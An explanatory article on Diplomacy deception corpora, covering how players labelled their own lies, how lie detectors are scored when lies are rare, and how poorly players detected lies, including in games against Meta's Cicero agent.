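# Detecting lies in human Diplomacy messages: the annotated corpora, the detectors and what they show

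## What counts as a lie in Diplomacy, and why look for lies there?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises that the rules don't require them to keep, and then all move their pieces at the same time. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. Chance only decides who plays which country. Players do well by persuading others and judging whom to believe.

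The messages players send each other are therefore good material for studying deception. In 2020 Peskov, Cheng and colleagues released 17,289 messages from 12 online games with their paper *It Takes Two to Lie*. The sender of each message had marked it as truthful or deceptive, and the receiver had marked whether they believed it. Researchers have since used this collection, the 2020 corpus, to test classifiers and language models as lie detectors. Players missed most of the lies they received, and classifiers trained to find those lies also miss most of them. The interpretation of these results depends on what the players considered a lie and on how researchers score detectors when lies are rare.

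### How the game works

The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War, and the players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025, *DipLLM*), of which 34 are supply centres. A player can keep one army or fleet for each supply centre they hold, and the first to hold 18 wins. Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and supply centres change owner only after the Fall turn.

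Players begin every turn by talking. Under the official rules, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of The Game of International Intrigue* (2008), they may bargain, threaten, spread rumours and meet in secret, and even written agreements are not binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit to hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet, carry an army across water. All the players reveal their orders at once, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

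Players need allies because of the support order. All units have the same strength, a province has room for only one of them, and a tie leaves the defender in place, so a lone unit cannot take a province that another unit is defending. A second unit, which may belong to a different player, can give up its own move to add its strength to the attack, and together the two can beat a lone defender. Early in the game nobody has enough units to overrun a neighbour alone, so players trade support. But only one of them can reach 18 centres, so a player who wants to win eventually has to turn on the allies who helped.

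In an invented Fall turn, Turkey has armies in Bulgaria and Constantinople, Russia has an army in Rumania, and Austria has armies in Serbia and Greece. Bulgaria and Rumania are both supply centres. Austria writes to Turkey, suggesting an attack on Rumania from Bulgaria and promising support from its army in Serbia. With that support, Turkey would attack at strength two against one and win. Turkey agrees, orders its army in Bulgaria into Rumania, and leaves its other army in Constantinople.

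When the orders are revealed, Austria's army in Serbia moves into Bulgaria with support from Greece. Turkey's unsupported attack on Rumania fails against an equal defender, so the Turkish army is still in Bulgaria when Austria attacks with a strength of two. The Turkish army cannot retreat, because every land province next to Bulgaria is either occupied or the one the attack came from, so Turkey must remove it. Austria takes a supply centre from Turkey. If Turkey had doubted the promise, it could have ordered the army in Bulgaria to hold and the army in Constantinople to support it, which would have matched Austria's strength and saved the province.

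Players call a betrayal like this a stab. The Wizards of the Coast rulebook illustrates a traffic jam on the board with a milder one, in which a Russian player promises to leave Prussia and then stays. But Renegade Game Studios, the current publisher, warns new players in its short *Quick Start Rules* that anyone who lies constantly will run out of willing allies. A lie is useful in Diplomacy because most of what players tell each other is true.

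### What counts as a lie

Peskov and colleagues gave their players the philosopher Frederick Siegler's definition, that someone who lies typically says what they "know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener". This is close to the definition that philosophers most widely accept. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) divides that definition into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

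On this account, whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind when making it. Austria's promise would still have been a lie if Turkey had seen through it. A lie can even be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

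Some actions that look like lies therefore fall outside the definition. Suppose Austria meant to support Turkey when it sent the message, but accepted a better offer from Russia an hour later. Austria's orders would be the same as if it had lied, and Turkey would still lose the army, but Austria would only have changed its plan. Both cases involve a broken commitment, which is an action that a player promises in a message but leaves out of their final orders. An outsider can find broken commitments by comparing messages with orders, but can't tell from this whether the player lied or later changed their mind. The outsider would also miss the lie when a player promises support without intending to give it, then changes their mind and gives it.

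Honest error is easier to distinguish from lying, at least in principle. If Russia tells Austria that Rumania will have no defenders, and Austria believes this and assures Turkey of it, Austria has not lied, even though the claim is false.

Omissions are harder to classify. In the invented turn, Austria never mentions its army in Greece. Under the traditional definition, silence cannot be a lie because the speaker has stated nothing. The definition also excludes misleading truths, such as Austria reminding Turkey that it gave support last year in the hope that Turkey will expect it again. Other writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying.

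The 2020 corpus follows the broader usage. Senders had only two labels, and Peskov and colleagues treat strategic omissions as deception along with outright falsehoods. They asked players to mark a long message as a lie if it mixed truth with lies, since the true parts may be there as cover. An actual lie in this corpus is thus a message that its sender marked as intended to deceive, and it may contain a good deal of truth. Even a detector that could check every factual claim would miss some of these lies.

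In one conversation on the dataset's web page, University of Maryland's *Diplomacy*, the labels do not match the events on the board. In Spring 1901 Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey and agrees to keep the Black Sea free of fleets, and marks both messages as lies. Turkey believes both. Russia marks everything it writes to Turkey after that as truthful, including a promise in 1903 to take its fleet out of the Black Sea. By Fall 1905 Turkey has no supply centres left and Russia is apologising for the stab. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether Russia's plans changed after 1903, Russia attacked without first writing anything it thought deceptive, or the player labelled a message carelessly.

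Promises about moves make up only part of the lying. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 actual lies in the corpus by keyword. They classed 286 of them, about a third, as deceptive moves because the messages contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". In one example, Russia tells Turkey that it will move into Warsaw and Galicia and asks for support. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey sincerely agreed to help. Feigned trust or loyalty accounted for 28 lies, false excuses for 27 and withheld information for 24, while 459 were classed as "other". (These counts add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unexplained.) Sorting by keyword is crude, and the figure for withheld information is probably too low, since people who leave something out seldom use a word that gives it away. Still, a method that only compares promises with orders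 cannot be applied to a large share of these messages.

A philosopher might object that nobody can really lie in a game whose rules permit it, but this objection seems to matter more for the ethics of lying in Diplomacy than for the study of how people do it. One definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites requires that the deceiver give no forewarning. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a speaker lies only when they think the listener has good reason to take them as sincere. Diplomacy players do have a general warning, but it does not help Turkey decide whether to believe a particular promise from Austria. Players also still trust one another. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used for training, receivers marked only 566 of 13,132 messages as deceptive.

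### Why researchers chose a game

Lies are hard to collect because people rarely admit to them. Peskov and colleagues give the examples of lawyers in depositions and people on dating sites. A third party can't reliably label the lies afterwards, because only the author of a message knows whether it was meant to deceive. Diplomacy players are unusually willing to admit their lies because they take pride in a good deception. In the 2020 games, they marked whether each message was a lie as they sent it. Their opponents marked whether they thought each message they received was a lie, so the corpus also records which lies were believed.

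Diplomacy players also have a real motive to lie, at least within the game, because they want to win. They choose when to lie, to whom and about what. In many interview studies, people lie because the experimenter has told them to, often in a single exchange with a few follow-up questions. Some text collections contain falsehoods that nobody told to deceive anyone, produced by negating true sentences or making up absurd ones. Peskov and colleagues quote the claim that Tipper Gore "was created in 1048". A Diplomacy game can run for a month, which gives a player time to build an ally's trust with true statements before exploiting it with a lie.

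Other games also give players a reason to lie, but many of them assign who the liars are. In Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, each player is either a deceiver or a potential victim for the whole game. Datasets built on such games tend to label the person, so a deceiver's honest remarks also count as deceptive. In Diplomacy, any player can lie to any other and may deceive one neighbour while being honest with another, and labels apply to individual messages.

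Privacy was another reason to look for lies in Diplomacy. Perjured testimony, fraudulent emails and secret recordings all involve real people and real harm, whereas messages about a board game expose very little. The drawback is that lying in the game differs from lying in ordinary life, since the rules permit it, everyone expects some of it, and its consequences end with the game. Peskov and colleagues accept that their set-up might not translate directly to real-world situations.

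### How to score a lie detector

The 842 actual lies in the 2020 corpus make up about 5% of its messages. With a base rate this low, accuracy, the most familiar measure of success, is no longer useful. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, a detector that never flags anything misses every lie but is still 95% accurate, because it is right about the 950 truthful messages.

Researchers therefore use measures that look at the lies directly:

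- precision = lies flagged ÷ all messages flagged
- recall = lies flagged ÷ all lies
- lie F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- macro F1 = (lie F1 + truth F1) ÷ 2

Precision is low when many of the messages a detector flags as lies are truthful, and a player who believes these false alarms could lose a loyal ally. Recall is low when the detector misses many lies, which could lead a player to lose a territory such as Bulgaria. Lie F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision that catches one lie in a hundred has a lie F1 of about 0.02, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5. Truth F1 is calculated the same way, but for detecting truthful messages. Some papers multiply all these scores by 100.

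Here are three imaginary detectors on the same 1,000 messages:

| Detector | Lies caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 50 | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Flags everything | 50 of 50 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Flags 40 messages, 10 of them lies | 10 of 50 | 93% | 25% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.59 |

Only the last of these could be of any use to a player, and its accuracy is lower than that of the detector that does nothing. (With no flags at all precision is zero divided by zero, and the usual convention is to set lie F1 to zero.)

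Macro F1 can also make a detector look better than it is. The detector that flags nothing scores 0.49, because macro F1 averages its nearly perfect F1 on truthful messages with its F1 of zero on lies. Real data give a similar result. Peskov and colleagues tested their models on 2,475 messages, including 207 lies, and always answering "truth" scored a macro F1 of 47.8 out of 100. A macro F1 in the fifties is therefore only a little better than no detection at all, whereas any lie F1 above zero means that the detector caught some lies.

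Those 207 lies are 8.4% of the test messages, well above the 5% in the whole corpus, and the share of lies affects a detector's scores. Suppose the third detector in the table still catches a fifth of lies and wrongly flags about 3% of truthful messages, but is run on 1,000 messages that include 100 lies. Its precision rises from 25% to about 41%, although it is no better at distinguishing lies from truthful messages.

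## What do the annotated corpora contain, and how were the labels made?

Peskov and colleagues needed players to report their own lies without spoiling the game, so they built the question into the chat. Players entered their orders on Backstabbr, a website that runs Diplomacy games, and messaged each other through a bot on Discord, a messaging app that many online Diplomacy players already used. The bot asked the sender whether each message was truthful or intended to deceive, and delivered it only after the sender answered. The receiver then marked it as truthful or as a lie. The bot also copied the state of the board from Backstabbr, so researchers know how strong each player was when a message was sent.

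In the 2020 games, senders chose their labels before anyone had moved, so they couldn't adjust them to fit how the turn went. After each game, players also filled in a survey about whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them. The betrayal corpus of Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) has no sender labels, and its betrayals were identified from the moves alone.

Neither the sender nor the receiver had a middle option. Peskov and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to call their own words a lie and would rather speak of degrees of deception. But the researchers kept the question as simple as possible because the players labeled the messages themselves, without special training. Players also had to answer it often. The 12 games, with seven players each, produced 17,289 messages, so the average player had to label about 200 sent messages and about as many received ones per game.

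### Players and pay

Peskov and colleagues recruited from the existing Diplomacy community. Some players were highly ranked online or had played over 100 tournament games, and others were inexperienced but committed. The veterans helped design the interface and define a lie in a way that suited the game. The researchers then invited good players back, judging them by how actively they took part, how they labelled messages and how well they did.

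About 80% of the players were male, and 95% spoke English as their primary language. Their ages ranged from 18 to 64. The average player was under 35, had played more than fifty games, and claimed to be a better than average liar. The corpus therefore mostly shows how experienced hobbyists lie. Some people played more than once, so fewer than 84 people filled the 84 seats.

Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game. The winner got another $24, or the survivors split it if they agreed to a draw, and the player with the most successful lies got $10. A lie was successful if the sender had marked the message as a lie and the receiver had believed it. People already play Diplomacy for free, so Peskov and colleagues mainly used the money to get them to finish their games and put up with the bot.

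### What is in the 2020 corpus

Peskov and colleagues divided the corpus by game. They trained their classifiers on nine games, adjusted the settings on one (the validation game) and tested the classifiers on two.

| Part of the corpus | Games | Conversations | Messages | Actual lies | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 189 | 13,132 | 591 | 4.5% |
| Validation and test | 3 | 63 | 4,157 | 251 | 6.0% |
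| Total | 12 | 252 | 17,289 | 842 | 4.9% |

The conversation counts come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which describes this corpus but apparently kept its title from another dataset. Seven players can form 21 pairs, so each game contributes 21 conversations. Keeping whole games together prevents a classifier from being trained on one half of a conversation and tested on the other, but the same person's messages could still appear in both training and testing.

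The amount of lying varies a good deal between games. In one game that Peskov and colleagues describe, senders marked 8% of messages as lies and receivers suspected 3%. Much of the lying came from Italy, who persuaded England to attack its long-time ally Germany and then attacked England as well. In 1907 the remaining players joined forces to stop Italy from winning. Italy told each of them privately that it would accept a five-way draw, and they believed it despite its record. Italy then attacked again and knocked out Austria. More lies were told in 1907 than in any other year of the game, and Italy won the $10 prize. Only three games are outside the training set, so one player like this can noticeably change the base rate of lies.

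Each message comes with its sender and receiver, both labels, the season and year, and its position in the conversation and in the game. The files also include the sender's number of supply centres and the power difference, which is that number minus the receiver's. They don't include orders, so checking whether a player kept a promise requires combining the messages with separate records of the games.

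Receivers left fewer than 10% of messages unlabelled, according to Hugging Face. Some of these gaps may not be random, since a defeated player has little reason to keep labelling. In the sample conversation published by the University of Maryland, the only message without a receiver's label is Russia's final apology to Turkey. Players and classifiers can be compared only on messages that the receiver labelled, so the 2,475 test messages that Peskov and colleagues use for this comparison may not be all the messages in the test games.

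At least one message is missing because it was so long that it crashed an early version of the bot. In that message, sent early in the game described above, Italy proposed that Germany join a surprise attack on France. Messages in the training games average about 21 words, although some run to several paragraphs.

The two labels give four possible combinations, which Peskov and colleagues named and illustrated:

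| Sender's label | Receiver's label | Name | Part of an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | Straightforward | "Just checking in, letting you know the embassy is open" |
| Lie | Truth | Deceived | "You, sir, are a terrific ally." |
| Truth | Lie | Cassandra | "I want to work as your partner." |
| Lie | Lie | Caught | "I sincerely wanted to work something out with you last turn" |

Most messages are honest and believed. In the training games, receivers suspected 566 messages of being lies, almost as many as the 591 actual lies, but most of the messages they suspected were honest.

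### Sorting the lies by type

Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies using very short keyword lists. A lie counts as a deceptive move if it contains "support", "move", "attack", "retreat", "convoy", "hold" or "bounce". If it contains none of these, "trust" or "friend" marks it as feigned loyalty, "no idea" or "not sure" as withheld information, and "sorry" or "busy" as a false excuse. Any remaining lie is labelled "other".

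These rules misclassify some lies. When Russia falsely agreed to keep its fleets out of the Black Sea, it wrote "Sounds good lets call a dmz in the black sea". (A DMZ is a demilitarised zone, which both players promise not to enter.) This is a lie about moves, but it contains none of the keywords, so it belongs under "other". Wongkamjan and colleagues give as an example of withheld information a message in which a player claims to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium. The rules put it in that category because it opens with "Not sure what your plan is". The count of 286 deceptive moves therefore misses some lies about moves, and may include lies about something else that happen to mention a move.

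The types also add up to 824 rather than 842 in the version of the paper that Wongkamjan and colleagues posted in June 2025, a month before publication. They should cover all 842 lies, because "other" includes every lie without a keyword. The difference of 18 is probably a counting or printing error, and it is too small to change the overall pattern.

### Games between people and Cicero

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, adapted the labelling to games against Cicero, a Meta agent that combines a language model with a strategic planner. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, so people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The players knew they would face a computer and had to guess which opponents were human.

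These games were much faster than the 2020 games. Players had ten minutes to negotiate on each turn, and a game usually ended after 14 movement turns, or about three hours. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. They collected no demographic information.

In the human–Cicero corpus, senders could mark a message as truthful, deceptive or neutral, while receivers still had two options. The players also used a looser notion of deception than in the 2020 corpus, marking broken commitments, lies about other players, hedging about the state of an alliance, and anything else they felt was deceptive. Because a lie is not quite the same thing in the two corpora, we should be careful when comparing how common lies are.

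The most useful addition was a record of players' plans before they talked. At the start of each turn, human players entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers logged the moves on which its language model based its messages. If Germany plans to sail to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then goes to Sweden, the record suggests that England persuaded Germany. The 2020 corpus can't show this because it has no orders from before the talks. The newer record still can't separate lies from changes of plan, since a player might form a new plan during the talks and drop it before the turn ends.

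The human–Cicero corpus has 27,665 messages, more than the 2020 corpus, but Cicero wrote 20,270 of them, and nobody labelled those when they were sent. People wrote the other 7,395 and marked 318 of them (4.3%) as lies. Receivers suspected 1,167 messages of being lies.

People sent 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Measured against the messages sent to each kind of opponent, people lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to humans. They still lied to Cicero more often, but the relative gap is much smaller than in the published percentages. The 45 lies between people are also a very small sample for studying how people deceive each other.

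### Tactic labels and unlabelled games

Other researchers have since added labels to the 2020 corpus. Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, studied how players negotiate, including when they give reasons, discuss moves or try to be friendly. They split the training messages into sentences, dropped any with fewer than five words, and sampled 16,000 of the rest. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence.

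The crowd workers reached the required 75% agreement on only one label, whether a sentence contained reasoning, such as a justification or a guess about another player's plans. Jaidka and colleagues then simplified the scheme and had five trained linguists relabel about 6,000 sentences for friendliness and for whose moves they discussed. Agreement rose to 90% for the moves of other players, but was between 73% and 74% for the speaker's own moves and the recipient's, slightly below the level required of the crowd workers.

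In the resulting data, 79% of sentences contain reasoning and 65% are friendly. About 45% discuss what the recipient should do, 25% discuss the speaker's own moves, and 10% discuss another player. All the sentences come from messages their senders had marked as truthful, because Jaidka and colleagues wanted to rule out differences between senders. We therefore can't use the labels to ask whether liars are friendlier or give more reasons than honest players.

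A later check casts further doubt on the crowd workers' labels. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), three of the authors labelled 128 messages for eight tactics. They agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd labels agreed with theirs much less, and language models given instructions and examples did better than the crowd. Li and colleagues therefore used a language model to label a larger collection of games.

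That collection came from WebDiplomacy, a website where people play Diplomacy. Its administrator selected games with more than three experienced and reliable players, removed those in which a player failed to submit orders, and sampled 4,000 of the rest. The records contain the board, the orders and the messages for every phase of each game.

Meta holds an archive of about 40,000 games from the same site and has given some researchers access to it. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that it contains 13 million messages from people and from Cicero, roughly 750 times as many as the 2020 corpus. Large collections with messages are unusual; an older dataset of 156,468 games, described on GitHub, includes messages for only 50 games on the standard map. But the players in Meta's archive never labelled their messages as truthful or deceptive, so researchers can search it for broken commitments but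 not for actual lies.

### How far can we trust the labels?

The $10 bonus in the 2020 games gave players a reason to label honest messages as lies. Receivers believed nearly every message, so a player could tell the truth, mark it as a lie and have it counted as a successful lie. Peskov and colleagues say they kept the bonus small compared with the money for finishing and winning. They also monitored the games during play and found nobody who marked more than about 20% of messages as lies. This probably rules out flagrant cheating, but a player who marked 10%, twice the average, would not have stood out.

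Players could also label too few of their lies. Someone in a hurry might choose "truthful" every time, and Peskov and colleagues describe no check for this. The bonus may have discouraged it, since a lie counted towards the bonus only if the sender labelled it as a lie.

Labelling may also have changed how people played. A player who has to declare each lie might tell fewer, or might enjoy deception more and tell extra ones. Receivers who have to judge every message might become more suspicious than usual. Peskov and colleagues say they designed the payments to keep play as normal as possible, but they report no games without labels for comparison, so we don't know how large these effects were.

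In the conversation between Italy and Germany, for example, Germany joked that it had replied slowly because it was away "Brewing Lagers". Italy wrote back that it didn't think Germany meant to deceive anyone, but that it would take the joke literally and mark it as a lie. Germany had marked the message as truthful, so the corpus counts it as an honest message that the receiver doubted, although Italy hadn't doubted Germany.

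Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the labels in the human–Cicero corpus more directly by having experts label messages from four games and comparing the results with the players' own labels. Players had marked 75 of the 1,611 messages sent by people as lies, and the experts agreed about only 3 of them. The experts also found 13 lies that the senders had marked as truthful. In one example, Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France agrees, marks its answer as truthful, and then moves into Burgundy.

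Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that the players' labels are sometimes wrong, though they allow that some players were honest at first and broke their word later. I would not assume that the players were mistaken about the 72 lies that the experts rejected.

The experts could see what a player wrote and did, but not what the player intended. Under the looser notion of deception, players could also mark hedging and feigned friendship that leave no trace on the board. The 13 extra lies are harder to dismiss, but France may have meant to stay out of Burgundy when it answered, so its answer may not have been a lie. If some of the 13 were real lies, a detector would be penalized for correctly flagging them.

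## How well do the players themselves spot lies?

Players in the 2020 games believed most of the lies they received. Peskov and colleagues measured this on their two test games, where 207 of 2,475 messages were lies. Receivers marked 42 of the 207 as lies, a recall of about 20%, and believed the other 165. Their lie F1 was 22.5 out of 100, and their macro F1 was 58.1.

The lie F1 can also be used to work out how many honest messages the receivers wrongly suspected. It equals twice the number of lies caught, divided by the number of actual lies plus the number of messages flagged. Receivers caught 42 of the 207 lies and had an F1 of 0.225, so they must have flagged about 166 messages. About 124 of these were honest, which puts the receivers' precision at about 25%.

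| | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver believed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lie | 42 | 165 | 207 |
| Truthful message | about 124 | about 2,144 | 2,268 |
| Total | about 166 | about 2,309 | 2,475 |

These counts also give a macro F1 of 58.1, so the reconstruction is probably right.

Players were therefore wrong about roughly three in four of the messages they suspected. They still did better than chance. They doubted 20% of the lies but only 5.5% of the honest messages, and their 166 flags caught 42 lies, where random flags would have caught about 14. But their lie F1 of 22.5 is low, since marking every message as a lie would score 15.4. That score also comes from only two games, so one gullible ally could account for many of the missed lies.

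### The figure of 88.3%

Peskov and colleagues write that "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", which cannot be right if it refers to recall. Receivers caught 42 of the 207 lies, according to the paper's own breakdown, and 88.3% would be about 183.

The figure does match the players' overall accuracy. Receivers correctly judged 42 lies and about 2,144 honest messages, which is 88.3% of the 2,475 total. Peskov and colleagues also warn that the number sounds better than it is because lies are so rare, which makes sense for accuracy but not for recall. The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, but anyone who quotes it will make the players seem more than four times as good at catching lies as they were.

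Someone who believed every message in the test games would have been right 91.6% of the time. The players did worse because they disbelieved more truthful messages than lies.

### Lies between people in the Cicero games

The human–Cicero corpus offers a second, much smaller test. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 2,276 messages that people received from other people. The senders had marked 45 as lies and the receivers suspected 162, but only 5 messages were in both groups, so the receivers suspected 11% of the lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these five as 0.2%, which is their share of all the messages.

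Some overlap would occur even if the players had no ability to detect lies. They suspected 7.1% of the messages, so if they had chosen them at random, they would have caught about 7.1% of the 45 lies:

45 × 162 ÷ 2,276 ≈ 3.2

Players who suspected messages at random would catch five or more lies about one time in five, so the result is no evidence that these players could tell lies from honest messages.

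It is also weak evidence that they couldn't. If every lie had the same chance of being caught, catching five out of 45 is consistent with a true recall of about 4% to 24%, which includes both the 7% expected from guessing and the 20% found in the 2020 test games. These players may have been worse at detecting lies, perhaps because they had only ten minutes per turn and were also trying to work out who was human, but 45 lies are too few to tell.

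Their precision was only 3%, partly because just about 2% of these messages were lies, compared with 8.4% in the 2020 test games. Even if the players had doubted lies and honest messages at the same rates as the 2020 players, their precision would have been only about 7%.

### Why people miss lies

In laboratory experiments, people are also poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged statements in real time, without training or special aids. On average, they correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% of statements overall. Researchers still use these results as the benchmark for human performance, as in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026).

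We can't compare the laboratory average of 54% directly with the Diplomacy players' 88.3%, because the experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths. The players correctly judged 94.5% of honest messages and 20.3% of lies. If they kept the same habits on an equal mix, they would score about 57%, slightly better than the laboratory average. But they would probably become more suspicious if half their messages were lies, so this is only a rough comparison.

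In both settings, people judge truths more accurately than lies. Psychologists call this the veracity effect. It follows from truth bias, which Levine defines as the tendency to presume that others are honest whether or not they are. Someone who believes almost everything will be right about almost all the truths and wrong about almost all the lies, so their overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of the messages are true. The Diplomacy players had a particularly strong truth bias. They believed about 93% of messages, whereas people judging at Bond and DePaulo's average rates would believe 57% of an equal mix of truths and lies.

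Timothy Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people passively accept what they hear unless something prompts them to consider deception. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, far below the 54% found when researchers ask people to judge whether someone is lying.

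Diplomacy's rules warn players in general terms that others may lie, but this may not make them very suspicious. Levine and Steve McCornack found in 1990 that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias without removing it.

If the theory is right, having to label every message prompted players to think about deception, and some of the 42 lies might have gone unnoticed in an ordinary game. But the figure might also be too low, because receivers labelled messages as they arrived. A player who believed a promise at first and became suspicious after talking to someone else may already have labelled it "truthful".

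According to a rival theory, which Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, call the Adaptive-Lie-Detector theory, people use reliable clues when they have them and otherwise guess that a message is honest because most messages are. The training games in the 2020 corpus fit this theory fairly well, since players suspected 4.3% of messages and 4.5% were lies. The game that Italy dominated fits it less well, since players suspected 3% of messages and 8% were lies. Both theories predict that people will believe most messages, so the overall rates are only weak evidence for one over the other.

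The theories agree more on how people catch lies. Levine argues that a speaker's manner is a poor guide, and that people do much better when they can consider motives, check facts and draw on what they already know. Diplomacy players can do some of this. In one lie that a receiver caught, the sender wrote, "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort," which the receiver could check with Turkey. Peskov and colleagues found that players were good at catching lies they could check with others. They were more likely to miss false promises of long-term alliances, which give the receiver little to check, and lies that included extensive apologies. A trained classifier caught some of these.

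### Is it sensible to believe almost everything?

Players would have judged the most messages correctly by believing nearly all of them, because about 95% of messages in the 2020 corpus are honest and a vague doubt is rarely strong enough to outweigh that. But players want to win, and believing a lie may hurt their chances much more, or much less, than doubting an honest ally.

Suppose that believing a lie costs a player L, doubting an honest message costs D, and the chance that the message is a lie is p. On average, doubting it is the better choice when

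p × L > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently L ÷ D > (1 − p) ÷ p.

A typical message in the corpus has about a 5% chance of being a lie, so a player should doubt it only if believing a lie would do more than 19 times as much harm as doubting the truth. Few messages meet that condition, because much of what players write is small talk or speculation, and the recipient loses little by believing it.

In the 2020 test games, about 25% of the messages that players suspected were lies, so acting on a suspicion was worthwhile if believing a lie would do more than three times as much harm as doubting the truth. Believing a false promise of support could easily do that much harm if it exposed a supply centre. Among people in the Cicero games, only 3% of suspected messages were lies, so believing a lie would have to do more than 31 times as much harm.

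For the same reason, players wouldn't benefit from just becoming more suspicious of everyone. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and that the two effects cancel out in experiments. They wouldn't cancel out in Diplomacy. If a player who receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them lies, becomes ten percentage points more likely to doubt any message, they will catch five more lies and doubt 95 more honest messages.

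Distrust might make people worse at judging lies. Stel and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, made some participants distrustful and found that they rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. The researchers attributed this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts the result because it conflicts with hundreds of others, and because cues such as blinking and looking away are mostly uninformative rather than misleading. The Diplomacy players couldn't see each other's faces in the chat, so those cues don't apply.

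Levine advises being suspicious only where deception is common or especially harmful. Diplomacy players can do this through their orders without deciding whether an ally is lying. In the invented turn from the first section, Turkey could have kept both armies defending Bulgaria, giving up a possible gain if Austria was honest. A player who does this may still mark the message as truthful, so the labels don't fully show how cautious players were.

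### Suspicion of Cicero

People suspected Cicero about twice as often as they suspected one another. They marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from it as lies (14.4%), compared with 162 of the 2,276 they received from people (7.1%).

Players were about twice as likely to suspect a lie from Cicero as from a person. It's unlikely that this was because Cicero lied more, since it broke its commitments less often than the human players did. But nobody labelled Cicero's messages as true or false when it sent them, so we can't count its actual lies.

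One possible reason is that people distrusted Cicero because it was a machine. By the later turns, many players knew which of their opponents were copies of Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored their guesses, and the average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers.

Cicero's messages may also have seemed less open or coherent. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, while 17% agreed that the AI players had. But people who had already decided to distrust the computer might have given the same answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how often players suspected Cicero before and after they had identified it, or show people the same messages labelled as coming from a human or a computer.

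Suspicion wasn't a reliable sign of deception in the experts' check of these games either. In four games, players suspected 289 of the 1,868 messages they received, and the experts agreed that 5 of them were lies. The experts found another 7 lies among the messages that players had believed. Suspecting the same number of messages at random would have caught about 2 of the 12 lies, so the players may have had some ability to spot them. But the experts rejected the other 284 suspicions, though some of those may still have been justified.

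### What players think of their own skill

Before the 2020 games, the average player rated themselves as average or better at noticing lies, and as better than average at telling them. The players went on to miss four out of five lies, but that doesn't prove their self-ratings wrong, because they were comparing themselves with other people, who are also bad at spotting lies. If the rough figure of 57% on an equal mix of lies and truths is right, they did slightly better than the average person in a laboratory. Their success as liars is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because receivers believed nearly everything, so even a clumsy lie had a good chance of working.

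*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that police officers and others with relevant expertise are not significantly better at detecting deception. Structured methods, such as strategic questioning or scoring a statement for particular kinds of detail, can raise accuracy to around 70%. Individuals also differ very little in ability, according to the evidence reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*. One apparent exception in Diplomacy is the player of Italy who won the prize for successful lies and, according to Peskov and colleagues, did not fall for other players' lies. But this is one player in one game, and some of the difference may be luck.

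The players who faced Cicero also rated their own play highly. Of the 25 who responded to the statement "I am really good at Diplomacy", at least half agreed and about 8% disagreed, although Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Fewer agreed that they could identify all the AI players (29%, with 33% disagreeing). They were much better at recognising Cicero, where their F-score reached 0.81, than at recognising lies in messages from other people, where their lie F1 was about 0.05.

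## Does the wording of a message give a lie away?

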